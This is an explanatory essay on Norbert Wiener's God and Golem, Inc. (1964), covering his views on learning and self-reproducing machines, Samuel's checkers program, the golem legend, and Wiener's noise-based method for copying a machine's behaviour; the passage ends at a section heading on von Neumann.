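# Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. (1964) on learning and self-reproducing machines

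## What is God and Golem, Inc., and why does it speak of God and golems?

Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* is a 99-page book about machines that learn, machines that copy themselves, and the religious ideas that both challenge. The MIT Press published it in 1964 with the subtitle *A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who earned his doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and joined the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at twenty-five, according to Da Capo Press's *Norbert Wiener*. He is best known as the founder of cybernetics, which he set out in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

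Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. The word comes from *kubernetes*, the Greek for steersman, as Ambrus notes in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (2020). A steersman sees how far the ship has drifted off course and adjusts the rudder. Engineers use the term feedback for this process of comparing results with the goal while acting and correcting the action. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, gives the example of an electric heater with a thermostat. The thermostat senses when the heater has warmed the room and cuts the current, then switches the heater on again when the room cools. Wiener thought that people mostly get what they want in the same way. On page 62, he describes them comparing their progress with what they expected while there is still time to turn back.

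Wiener defines a machine on page 32 as a device that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones, setting aside the view of a machine as a source of power. A message is any sequence of quantities that represent signals, such as a varying voltage, and the output at a given moment depends on the input up to that moment. Engineers call such a device a transducer. The definition doesn't depend on what the device is made of and fits a nerve about as well as a telephone, which is why Wiener can discuss living things and machines in the same terms.

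### How the book came about

Wiener worked out the material in a lecture course at Yale in January 1962 and a philosophical seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. In the preface, signed on 30 August 1963, he says that he then rewrote and reorganized all of it. He died on 18 March 1964, according to the website Brain Pickings. A year later the book won the National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion. It was the second winner in that category, according to the list in Minnesota State University Moorhead's *National Book Awards*.

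Much of the thinking in *God and Golem, Inc.* came from Wiener's earlier work. He had written *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to explain the social side of cybernetics to general readers, and he says in the preface to *God and Golem* that he has kept the earlier book's ideas and many of its comments. In 1960 he published an article in *Science* on the dangers of machines that exceed their makers' understanding. The second edition of *Cybernetics* followed in 1961, and its ninth chapter contains the mathematics that he paraphrases for lay readers in *God and Golem*. He returned to the subject because developments he had anticipated were now happening; unemployment from automation, he wrote, was "no longer conjectural".

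On page 11, Wiener names three points at which cybernetics touches religion. The first is machines that learn, such as a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with play. The second is machines that reproduce, for which he sketches a way to copy a device by recording how it responds to electrical noise. The third is the joint work of people and machines, which gets the longest discussion and includes most of the book's moral argument.

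Wiener adapts the Gospel saying about Caesar to divide work between people and computers, giving to man what is man's and to the computer what is the computer's. He says the brain can work with vague ideas that the computers of his day would have to reject as formless (p. 73). He therefore argues that an expert linguist should criticize a translating machine's work, and that a diagnostic machine should pick out evidence but leave a doctor to complete the diagnosis. He expected that a machine completing diagnoses alone by a fixed method would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". He was also helping to develop artificial hands controlled by electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm, and he points out that pressure gauges in the fingers could send a sense of touch back to the skin of the stump.

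### A creator who can lose to his creature

Wiener discusses machines alongside God because learning and reproduction were two of the abilities people used to distinguish living things from made ones, and both had religious significance. He says on page 12 that it is hard to see how a being that cannot learn could have anything to do with religion. And if God made man in his own image, then making things in one's own image seems to be a privilege of creators and living creatures that no machine should share. A machine that learns or builds others like itself therefore does something that was supposed to be reserved for God and living creatures.

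Wiener expected this to offend. On pages 4 and 5 he lists, with heavy irony, the rules of a respectable thinker: never discuss God and man in the same breath, nor man and the lower animals, nor living beings and machines. Braiterman, a scholar of religion, thinks the book's purpose is to attack the last of these taboos (*Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, 2012). Wiener admits that he will have to force religious situations into a cybernetic frame, and he defends this by comparing it to the anatomist's use of a knife.

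Wiener first has to deal with the idea of omnipotence. He considers the old riddle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener thinks the riddle is more than a quibble, and he compares it to the problem of treating infinity as an ordinary number. "Infinity divided by infinity" has no fixed value. As *x* grows without limit, *x* divided by *x* stays at 1, *x* divided by *x*² shrinks to 0, and *x* divided by the square root of *x* grows without limit, although both halves of each fraction go to infinity. "Omnipotent" is misleading in a similar way because it seems to name a definite quantity of power. Wiener says it is a loose way of asserting very great power, an expression of reverence (pp. 7–8).

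Wiener then turns to the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic of Satan's revolt. In both, the Devil plays a game against God, for the soul of Job or the souls of mankind. In the orthodox Jewish and Christian view, the Devil is one of God's creatures, since otherwise there would be two independent powers, one good and one evil. The game is therefore between a creator and something he made. Only a fool would play against an all-powerful, all-knowing creator, and tradition holds that the Devil is no fool. Wiener concludes that if the contest is real, God is "something less than absolutely omnipotent" and may very well lose (p. 17).

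Wiener treats the theology quickly. A believer could reply that the trial of Job tests Job, and that God may know how it will end and still have reasons to let it run. Wiener does not consider this reply, but he does not need to refute it, because he uses the two stories to raise the question of whether a maker, even one of limited powers, can have a real contest with the thing he made. The inventor of a game-playing machine is certainly a limited creator, and Samuel's program did beat Samuel for a time. Ambrus softens the argument by having God confine himself to the role of a "limited creator", but Wiener uses that phrase for the inventor and treats the limit on God's power as real.

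Jerome Wiesner, a dean at MIT, accepted the National Book Award on Wiener's behalf and got the book's argument backwards. WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017) reports that he told the audience that since man cannot threaten God, the machine cannot threaten man. Wiener had argued from the opposite premise, that God could be cast down and Satan could take the throne. Wiesner came closer to the book at the press conference beforehand. According to Publishers Weekly's *Press Conference* (1965), he joked that a computer might pick the next winner, and that it would all depend on how well somebody could define a judge's job.

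### Sorcery, simony and the gadget worshiper

In the opening chapter, Wiener proposes to use machines to help explain religion. From page 49, halfway through the book, he mostly uses religion, especially the idea of sorcery, to judge what people do with machines.

Two centuries earlier, Wiener says, a scholar who claimed to build machines that learned games or reproduced would have ended up before the Inquisition. He explains the sin through the Black Mass, the sorcerer's parody of the Catholic rite. The sorcerer, he points out, shares the believer's view that a priest really does turn the bread into the body of Christ and that the consecrated bread can then work miracles. He differs only in using that power, which is good in itself, for his own advantage.

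A related sin is simony, the trade in church offices and the powers that go with them. It is named after Simon Magus, who in the Bible tries to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter. Wiener has some sympathy for Simon, who must have thought he was making a fair offer. He adds that inventors see the same puzzled hurt in a captain of industry when they decline to sell. On page 52 he applies both ideas to his own time, arguing that using "the magic of modern automatization" for personal profit or to let loose nuclear war is simony or sorcery, whether or not one believes in God.

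Wiener insists that studying automata is a legitimate use of human curiosity, and that setting fixed bounds to curiosity stultifies the mind. He doesn't consider making the machines part of the sin, but he objects to the motives of some people, whom he calls gadget worshipers. These are engineers, and organizers of engineers, who are impatient with human beings for being undependable. He knew the type best from American business but was sure that it flourished under communism too. He says you can recognize such a man by the meek subordinates he picks. When machines become able to do his subordinates' work, the man is delighted, because he has found a servant that is efficient, quick and "never talking back".

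A human assistant who sees his employer doing something shabby may object, or at least look doubtful. A machine servant, like the slave of Aladdin's lamp, will do neither. This is a problem because the employer loses a check on his conduct, even if he never valued it.

Another motive is the wish to avoid blame, though Wiener concedes that it is harder to prove in any given case. Castaways draw lots to decide whom they will eat first. Armies issue some blank cartridges to a firing squad so that no soldier has to think he fired a fatal shot. Adolf Eichmann, on trial for his part in the murder of the European Jews, pleaded that he had followed his superiors' orders. A machine is even better than a superior for shifting blame, because people presume that it is objective and cannot fully understand what it does. Wiener expected the official who starts the last atomic war to ease his conscience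 this way. The idea goes back at least to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Collet quotes Wiener's warning that whoever hands his responsibility to a machine throws it to the wind and will see it come back on the storm.

### The first reviews

J. Michael Crichton, the future novelist, reviewed the book for the Harvard student newspaper in the spring of 1964. His review, *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, called it "fascinating and frustrating". He complained that Wiener treated religion only secondarily, in spite of the subtitle, and that many of the points were beyond anyone without advanced mathematics. He also thought that Wiener leapt from idea to idea like a mountain goat, which was impressive to watch but hard to follow. The first complaint fits the later chapters, which use religious vocabulary to discuss automation. Wiener acknowledges the difficulty on page 38, where he tells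 readers who dislike rough going to skip what follows. The publisher's description in Penguin Random House's *God & Golem, Inc*, however, promises that readers need no highly technical knowledge.

Neville Moray was kinder to the book when he reviewed the 1965 British edition for the Catholic journal *New Blackfriars*. In his review, *God and Golem Inc*, he granted that many readers would find Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians. He put most of the blame on the theologians, for using language that nobody in another discipline could understand. He valued Wiener's concern over people who surrender their responsibility to machines, and he recommended the book highly, even at eighteen shillings for 95 pages.

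### The golem in the title

Neither reviewer discussed the golem. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a holy man brings to life. The best-known story is about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, the rabbi shaped a man of clay and put the name of God in its mouth, and it came to life as a mute servant that protected the city's Jews from attack. Each Friday he put it to rest for the Sabbath. One Friday he forgot, and the golem swelled and went on a rampage until the rabbi tore the name from its mouth and it fell back into a lump of clay.

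The story appeared long after the rabbi's lifetime. Ambrus dates the earliest text that sets it in Prague to 1834. In an older version from Poland, another rabbi stops his overgrown clay servant by rubbing a letter from its forehead, and the clay falls on him and crushes him. According to The New Atlantis's *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, the familiar modern version draws most heavily on a 1909 book that Yudl Rosenberg wrote and passed off as a centuries-old manuscript.

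Apart from the title, Wiener mentions the golem in only two places, and in neither does it run wild, though any of these stories would seem to suit a book on dangerous machines. On pages 49 and 50, the golem comes into a joke about patronage. Wiener says a scholar with suspicious machines might have escaped the Inquisition if he could convince a great patron of his usefulness, as Rabbi Loew convinced the Emperor Rudolf. In the same way, a modern inventor who can persuade a computer company that his magic will serve it may cast black spells until doomsday without the least risk. The other mention is on page 95, the last page of the text, where Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem". He adds that he has said so already, which is not quite right, since the earlier passage compares the inventors, not their creations.

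The golem stands for the made thing. Wiener says he has treated creative activity as a single subject, from God to the machine, and offers this as his excuse for the title. He never explains the "Inc.". It may mean that God, man and machine belong to one firm, or it may refer to the earlier mention of a computer company that shelters its sorcerers. The publisher's description asks whether God is to golem as man is to machines, which muddles the scheme because Wiener's golem is made by a rabbi and so belongs with the machines.

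Wiener drew his warnings not from the golem legend but from the *Thousand and One Nights*, Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, and above all W. W. Jacobs's tale of a monkey's paw that grants wishes with terrible consequences. He could have used the golem for the same lesson, since modern retellings often have it cause harm by taking commands literally, as EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)* notes. Collet wonders whether he passed over it because his upbringing had put Jewish tradition out of reach. Wiener's parents hid from him that the family was Jewish, and he found out only at fifteen. He later likened his father, who had schooled him ferociously, to Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue came alive. Collet's explanation is a guess, and by 1964 Wiener knew the golem well enough to use it in his title.

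Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, made the comparison in earnest a year later. He had proposed that the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, call its new computer Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. The computer's builder, Chaim Pekeris, agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name, which he did at the dedication on 17 June 1965. Collet reports that Scholem claimed two Jewish mathematicians, John von Neumann and Wiener, as spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew. Michael Rosen's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes him as saying that they had contributed more than anyone else to "the magic that has produced the modern Golem". In these accounts, Scholem does not mention Wiener's book, which had won its prize three months before.

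Scholem gave the warning that Wiener had left out, that a golem may outgrow its maker's control and turn destructive. He also doubted that the golem of Prague could ever correct its mistakes, whereas the new one in Rehovot seemed able, as the National Library of Israel quotes him, "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself".

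## How does a machine learn to beat the person who programmed it?

Scholem admired the computer at Rehovot for its ability to learn, and *God and Golem* defines learning precisely. On page 14, Wiener takes a machine that converts messages by some rule and adds a criterion of merit, which measures how well the machine performs. The machine learns if it adjusts its rule to score better on this criterion. A machine can meet this definition because it doesn't require consciousness or understanding.

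Games suit the definition because anyone can tell who has won. Wiener sets aside games that people have fully solved, such as tick-tack-toe, where a player who knows the right policy can always get at least a draw. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that any game could in theory be solved by following every line of play to its end. Nobody in 1964 could do that for checkers or chess, so a machine had to judge moves as people do, by rough signs of good play.

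### Scoring the moves, then the weights

A checkers player usually benefits from having more pieces than the opponent, more freedom to move, and control of more of the board. A program can measure each of these for every legal move, multiply each measurement by a weight, and add up the results. Wiener calls the total a figure of merit (p. 19). The machine plays the move with the highest total.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. Wiener mentions two possible sets for command, mobility and number of pieces, 10:3:2 and 9:4:4, without working an example. Suppose that the machine has two legal moves, with these measurements:

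| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total under 10:3:2 | Total under 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 + 3 + 0 = 23 | 18 + 4 + 0 = 22 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 | 9 + 8 + 8 = 25 |

The first set of weights selects move A and the second selects move B, although the board is the same.

A machine whose weights never change has what Wiener calls a rigid chess personality. He takes the idea from chess by mail, where a player sees only written moves but soon learns whether the opponent is hasty or easily tricked. Against a rigid player, a trick that works once will always work. A learning machine records its games and uses them to evaluate its weights, adjusting them so that situations found mainly in games it wins score higher and those found mainly in games it loses score lower. If a machine with the weights 10:3:2 kept losing after moves like A, it might shift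 toward 9:4:4 and start choosing B, and an opponent who had been exploiting its preference for A would need a new trick.

Wiener says only that the revision can be done in many ways. Revision is difficult because a lost game does not show which move caused the loss. The games in Samuel's experiments averaged 34 moves a side, and a losing player may have made 33 good ones. Much of the ingenuity in Samuel's program went into this problem.

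### Inside Samuel's program

Samuel described the program in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. He calculated that playing out every line in checkers would mean considering about 10⁴⁰ moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three moves per billionth of a second, so the program looked only a short way ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further when a capture was pending, since a score in the middle of an exchange would be misleading. Then it scored the positions at the end of each line with a weighted sum like Wiener's.

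The program had to judge each move by the opponent's best reply, not by the highest-scoring position the move could lead to. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to positions worth 8 and −3 to the program, while another allows replies that lead to positions worth 2 and 1. A sensible opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −3 and the second with the reply worth 1, so the program plays the second. This procedure, called minimax, works backward from the end of the search, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the program does.

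Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it met in play along with their scores from its search. If a later search ended three moves ahead at a stored position, the stored score already covered three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the new result and build on that. To save space, the program deleted positions it had not used for a long time. Samuel also had to lower a score slightly for each move it was away, because otherwise the program rated every path to victory equally and could take longer than necessary to finish a won game.

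With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played very good openings and recognized most winning and losing endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel judged it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

His other method, which he called generalization, is the one that resembles Wiener's account. The program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula instead of storing positions. The formula used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38, which included mobility and control of the center. If a term repeatedly proved the least useful, the program moved it to the bottom of the list of unused terms and tried the one at the top. The advantage in pieces was a separate term with a fixed weight, because reversing its sign would have made the program play "give-away"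 checkers.

The program adjusted its weights by comparing an early score with a later one. Suppose it scored a position at 4, and at its next turn its look-ahead search gave a score of 7. The later score drew on more of the game, so the earlier one was probably too low. The program counted the difference of 3 as evidence for the terms that had raised the early score and against those that had lowered it. It kept a running record of how well each term's contribution agreed with these corrections, and reset the weights from that record.

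In Wiener's description, the results of whole games determine how the weights change, but Samuel's program could learn in the middle of a game. This method is now called temporal-difference learning, and Sutton, who developed its general theory, calls Samuel's program its earliest and best-known use.

The method is risky because the program checks its scores against other scores of its own. A formula that always gave the same answer would pass this check perfectly and be useless. Samuel noted in a footnote that the program might end up counting the squares on the board, and he relied on the fixed term for pieces to prevent this.

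Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, and used the results to adjust their weights. Alpha could change its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel introduced this drastic step because a program that makes only small improvements can get stuck with weights that are better than similar ones but still poor.

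### The experiments

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The early games were extremely poor, but by the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven games, yet Samuel reports that the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The scores don't measure its strength very well, because whenever Alpha improved enough to win, Beta received the same improvement.

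Samuel found the learning surprisingly fast but erratic. Bad play by an opponent often misled the program, because an unexpected gain made its earlier score look too low. He made it respond more cautiously to such gains, slowed the replacement of terms, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights. In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The weights were also much more stable. But Samuel acknowledged that Alpha's results improved partly because Beta copied its weights less often, so Alpha was often playing an opponent that had stopped improving. The copying was less frequent partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled it for some of the tests.

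Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. This was a low standard, since Samuel described himself in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, as "not a very good checker player". Wiener reports that the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently after a day or so of practice, until Samuel took some instruction and began to win again (p. 22).

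Wiener uses the defeat to answer people who say that the designer must have built all of the machine's intelligence into it. He argues that if Samuel had foreseen all of the machine's habits, he would have beaten it easily. But the defeat alone doesn't prove his point, because a program with fixed weights might also beat its author by looking further ahead than he can, even if he knows exactly how it scores a position. The weights are better evidence. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program detected that many of its terms had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting good features as bad or bad ones as good. It corrected them through play, without Samuel telling it the right answer.

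### How good did it become?

In 1964, Wiener thought the program might begin to approach master level with a little more study of the end game (p. 23). He had gone further in an earlier essay, quoted in Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), saying that checkers programs already played better than a master up to the end game. Samuel's own claims were much more modest.

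The program's most famous success was a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM advertised as one of the country's best. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led development of a much stronger program called Chinook, analyzed the game in a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey had no tournament results to support IBM's claim and did not win the state championship until 1966. At move 16, Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the machine a king and got him nothing in return. The machine later made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed it and thought the machine had played a perfect ending.

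He did better in the rematch, six games played by postcard over more than five months, winning one and drawing five. In 1966, according to the University of Alberta, the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel instead dates the Hellman games to 1965 and says that Hellman won four by mail but drew a hurried fifth game over the board. Neither account is evidence that the program was close to master strength.

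Even so, the Nealey game convinced many people that computers had mastered checkers, and researchers largely neglected the game for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked a representative of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his checkers research proposal, the man asked whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier.

Samuel was more critical. In a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that his hopes for a later version of the program "were never realized". Players well below master strength had discovered its limitations and could steer it into positions it played very badly. This counts against Wiener's suggestion that a learning machine avoids the fixed weaknesses of a rigid one. A machine can revise its weights and still have a permanent weak spot if none of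 its terms describes what is going wrong. Samuel's program could choose among the terms he had supplied but could not create new ones.

The epilogue is also relevant to Wiener's claim that the machine's way of learning was "no different in principle" from a person's. Samuel pointed out that people learn from experience, from watching good play, and from experts who explain their thinking. His program had never had such explanations. He attributed its improvement more to "brute speed" than to any great merit in the method.

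### The end of chess, and of checkers

On page 24, Wiener reports a forecast from friends who played chess reasonably well. They expected chess machines to reach the master class in ten to twenty-five years, and thought people would then lose interest in the game. Counting from the book's publication, that would be between 1974 and 1989.

The friends were right about the machines. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, earned the US rank of master in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The friends had judged the pace much better than Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Papert recalls that Simon predicted in 1957 that a program would be world champion within ten years. Wiener expected the Asian board game Go to remain a challenge after chess, and it did until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the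 world's best players.

Checkers took longer than Wiener expected. Chinook, which Schaeffer's team began in 1989, earned the right to play for the world title in 1990 and narrowly lost to the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. It won the championship in 1994, according to Science News, but Tinsley had withdrawn from the rematch because of illness. By 1996, it was much stronger than any human player, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007).

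The same paper announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The team worked backward from the end of the game to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play that mattered reached positions whose results they knew. This is close to the complete theory that von Neumann had imagined, and it involved almost no learning. The proof provides a strategy that never loses from the start of the game, though it doesn't give the best move in every position.

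Checkers did not lose its interest when it was solved, although Wiener had written that a game loses all interest once people have a complete theory of it (p. 15). In the paper announcing the proof, Schaeffer and colleagues describe checkers as a game enjoyed by millions. Solitaire Laboratory's *Checkers and Draughts* reports that it has recently spread beyond the English-speaking world to countries including Pakistan and Ukraine, and Pask's *Complete Checkers* (2025) runs to five volumes. Wiener did have a point about the "cut-and-dried" play of experts, since the first three moves in tournaments are chosen at random to avoid the standard opening position, which players consider boring. But the theory of checkers is stored in a computer and players can't memorize it, so they still have to think.

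Millions of people still play chess online, and professionals prepare for matches with programs that none of them can beat. In backgammon, a learning machine improved human play. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the 1990s. Its first version played 300,000 games against itself, was rewarded only for winning, and matched the best earlier programs, which had relied on human expertise. Later versions played about as well as the best people. Experts adopted some of its opening moves, and tournament play improved as similar programs became widely available.

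### When nobody can say who won

Wiener thought that learning machines would spread to many other fields, as long as each task had a clear and objective criterion of merit (p. 25). Checkers players may not know how to win, but they can always tell when they have won. Wiener contrasts this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the hoops are soldiers who wander about the field, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and ordering executions. A machine could play this game forever without learning a successful policy, because the game has no criterion for success.

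Translation falls between the two. Some translations are plainly better than others, but nobody has a rule that measures how good they are. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted machines to translate each other's documents, and Wiener warned that even a small error could be serious if a government acted on it. He considered a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and another translates it back. Someone who knows English then checks whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original (p. 78). He regarded this test as necessary but not sufficient; two machines that passed the English along unchanged would do perfectly on it.

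Wiener relied on an expert linguist to teach the translating machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher would, and to criticize its work. The machine could offer several versions of a sentence and let the expert choose the best. In time it might learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course, but Wiener still wanted the translation office to keep a linguist whose judgment people could trust (pp. 79–80).

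Developers now use a similar method to train language models. People compare answers to the same request, and the developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Wiener wanted the human expert to keep judging the work, but in this method the second model does most of the judging.

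## How can one machine make another in its own image?

Samuel's program learned during its own working life. Wiener thinks that a species also learns, through natural selection, and that it can do so only because its members reproduce (p. 13). He therefore asks next whether a machine can reproduce. He answers yes and offers what mathematicians call an existence proof. He describes one method that would work, without claiming that it is the only method or that living things use it (p. 30).

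Wiener's answer depends on the difference between a pictorial image, which looks like its original, and an operative image, which does what the original does (p. 31). Pygmalion's statue was only a pictorial image of his ideal woman until the gods brought it to life and it could also act like her. A lathe that copies the shape of a gunstock makes a usable gunstock because a gunstock has such a simple purpose. An electric circuit does something more complicated, but a press that prints its pattern in metallic ink can also produce a working circuit. These copies resemble their originals, but an operative image doesn't have to. Wiener cares only about whether the copy turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones.

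### Testing a machine with noise

To copy what a machine does, an engineer has to know how it responds to every possible input. This is fairly easy for a linear circuit, whose response to two signals added together is the sum of its responses to each. The engineer feeds in smooth waves, one frequency at a time, and records how the circuit changes their size and timing. Other signals are sums of such waves, so these results also predict the circuit's response to them. A circuit that squares its input isn't linear. It turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4, but 3 into 9 instead of 5. Testing it with separate waves doesn't show how it will respond to them combined.

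For nonlinear machines, Wiener uses random noise as the test signal. An electric current produces such noise because its electrons arrive at irregular intervals. Engineers call this the shot effect, and in 1964 they could order a generator for it from a catalogue (p. 34). Given enough time, the noise will match any finite stretch of signal as closely as desired. Wiener concludes that a machine's response to noise contains its response to any other signal (p. 35).

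He calls a machine whose inside is unknown a black box, and one whose structure is known a white box. The copying then goes as follows:

1. Feed the noise into the black box.
2. Feed the same noise into a bank of white boxes, each of which performs a different known operation.
3. Multiply the black box's output by the output of one white box, moment by moment, and average the product over a long time. Do the same for every white box.
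4. Use each average to set a dial that strengthens, weakens or reverses that white box's output.
5. Add up the adjusted outputs.

The total behaves like the black box. The apparatus can set the dials directly from the averages, so nobody needs to read a scale and turn them by hand (p. 44).

### Why the averages are the right settings

Let *y*(*t*) be the black box's output at time *t*, and let *Q*ₙ(*t*) be the output of white box number *n*. The setting for that box is

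*c*ₙ = average of *y*(*t*) × *Q*ₙ(*t*)

and the copy's output is *c*₁*Q*₁ + *c*₂*Q*₂ + *c*₃*Q*₃ and so on.

The method relies on three properties of the white boxes (p. 42). They are closed, meaning that a sum of enough of them can approximate any machine of the relevant class. They are normal, meaning that the average of the square of each box's output is 1. They are also orthogonal, meaning that the average of the product of any two different boxes' outputs is 0.

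Suppose the black box is 3*Q*₁ − 2*Q*₂, though the engineer doesn't know this. Multiplying its output by *Q*₁ gives 3*Q*₁² − 2*Q*₁*Q*₂. The average of *Q*₁² is 1 and that of *Q*₁*Q*₂ is 0, so the product averages 3. Multiplying by *Q*₂ gives 3*Q*₁*Q*₂ − 2*Q*₂², which averages −2. Every other white box gives an average of 0, so the engineer has recovered the recipe without opening the black box.

Strictly speaking, these are averages over every noise signal that the generator might produce, and nobody could test them all. Wiener instead uses a theorem from mathematical physics. For shot noise, the average over one endless run equals the average over all possible runs, with probability 1 (p. 43). A real run has to stop, so the dial settings will be slightly inaccurate.

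Wiener adds, for "the stray mathematician" among his readers, that the white boxes output products of Hermite polynomials in the Laguerre coefficients of the input's past (p. 40). Chapter 9 of *Cybernetics* has the same formula. Amar Bose, then a doctoral student at MIT, had explained both the polynomials and the coefficients more fully in *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems* (1956).

Laguerre coefficients summarize what the input has been doing. Each is a weighted total of past values,

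*u*ₙ = ∫₀^∞ *x*(−*t*) *h*ₙ(*t*) *dt*

where *x*(−*t*) is the input *t* seconds ago and *h*ₙ is a fixed pattern of weights that fades away for the distant past. A fairly simple electrical network can produce these totals. When the input is shot noise, they vary independently of one another, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread.

Hermite polynomials supply the nonlinearity. After the constant 1, the first two are *u* and (*u*² − 1)/√2. If *u* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, these are orthogonal. Their product, (*u*³ − *u*)/√2, averages zero because its positive and negative values cancel. A typical white box multiplies polynomials in different coefficients, such as *u*₁ × (*u*₂² − 1)/√2. Bose concluded from this arrangement that an engineer can imitate any machine of this class, however complicated, with a linear network that keeps track of the past, followed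 by a nonlinear circuit with no memory.

### The cost of a general method

The number of white boxes grows very quickly. With 10 Laguerre coefficients, there are 286 possible terms up to degree 3 and 3,003 up to degree 5. Bose's count was larger because he included every combination of a fixed number of polynomials in each coefficient. Four polynomials for each of ten coefficients give 4¹⁰ terms, or more than a million. The terms require devices that multiply two voltages, which were expensive and hard to make accurate. Bose judged the theory to be "of greater theoretical than practical interest" for the time being. Wiener conceded the expense but said that it was not "of the same order as possibility" (p. 41), which is a fair defense of an existence proof.

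Dennis Gabor, a physicist at Imperial College London whose work Wiener cites, built a related machine. In *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself*, Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock (1961) describe a computer with 18 inputs and 94 adjustable terms. To imitate an unknown device, it ran repeatedly through a record of that device's input and output, changing one coefficient after each run so that the error kept shrinking. It could learn from a representative record instead of shot noise. But 94 terms were few for 18 inputs, which have 190 possible terms up to degree 2 alone.

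Wiener's method cannot copy some machines. He excludes those that break into oscillation by themselves (p. 42), and Bose adds that the effect of the remote past must fade. An alarm that stays on forever after one signal fails this condition. The method can also miss rare responses. If an electronic lock opens only to one long sequence of pulses, the noise would eventually contain that sequence, but perhaps not for centuries, and a copy made after an hour's test would never open. Wiener's claim about knowing a machine's response to any input therefore holds only in the limit of endless testing.

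Engineers kept the noise test but found other ways to do the analysis. A group at MIT that included Y. W. Lee, M. Schetzen and Bose worked on measuring a system's kernels, as they report in *Statistical Communication Theory*. A kernel is a table of weights for past inputs. The first-order kernel has a weight for each past moment, the second-order kernel has one for each pair of moments, and so on. The engineer multiplies the output by delayed copies of the noise and averages the product, which gives the kernels without a bank of Laguerre circuits.

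Physiologists adopted the approach too, and by 1978 they had a textbook on using white noise to analyze living systems, a book cited in *Efficient Approximation of Volterra Series for High-Dimensional Systems* (2025). The growth in terms is still a problem. A model that uses 100 past moments needs about 10,000 entries in its second-order table and about a million in its third-order table. Most applications therefore stop at second order, according to *Coarse-Grained Nonlinear System Identification* (2020), which proposes a more compact model and tests it on how a tungsten filament's brightness depends on voltage. Researchers are still refining the method, and *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input* (2026) examines inputs that do not follow the bell curve. Unlike Wiener, who wanted a second machine, these researchers want a description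 of a system.

### Von Neumann's machine that builds its own offspring

Wiener's method of copying gives a function to a blank white box that already has its circuits and dials. In this respect it is more like recording onto a blank tape than giving birth. Wiener framed his question to allow for this, asking whether one machine could bring another "of a general sort" to reproduce it (p. 29).

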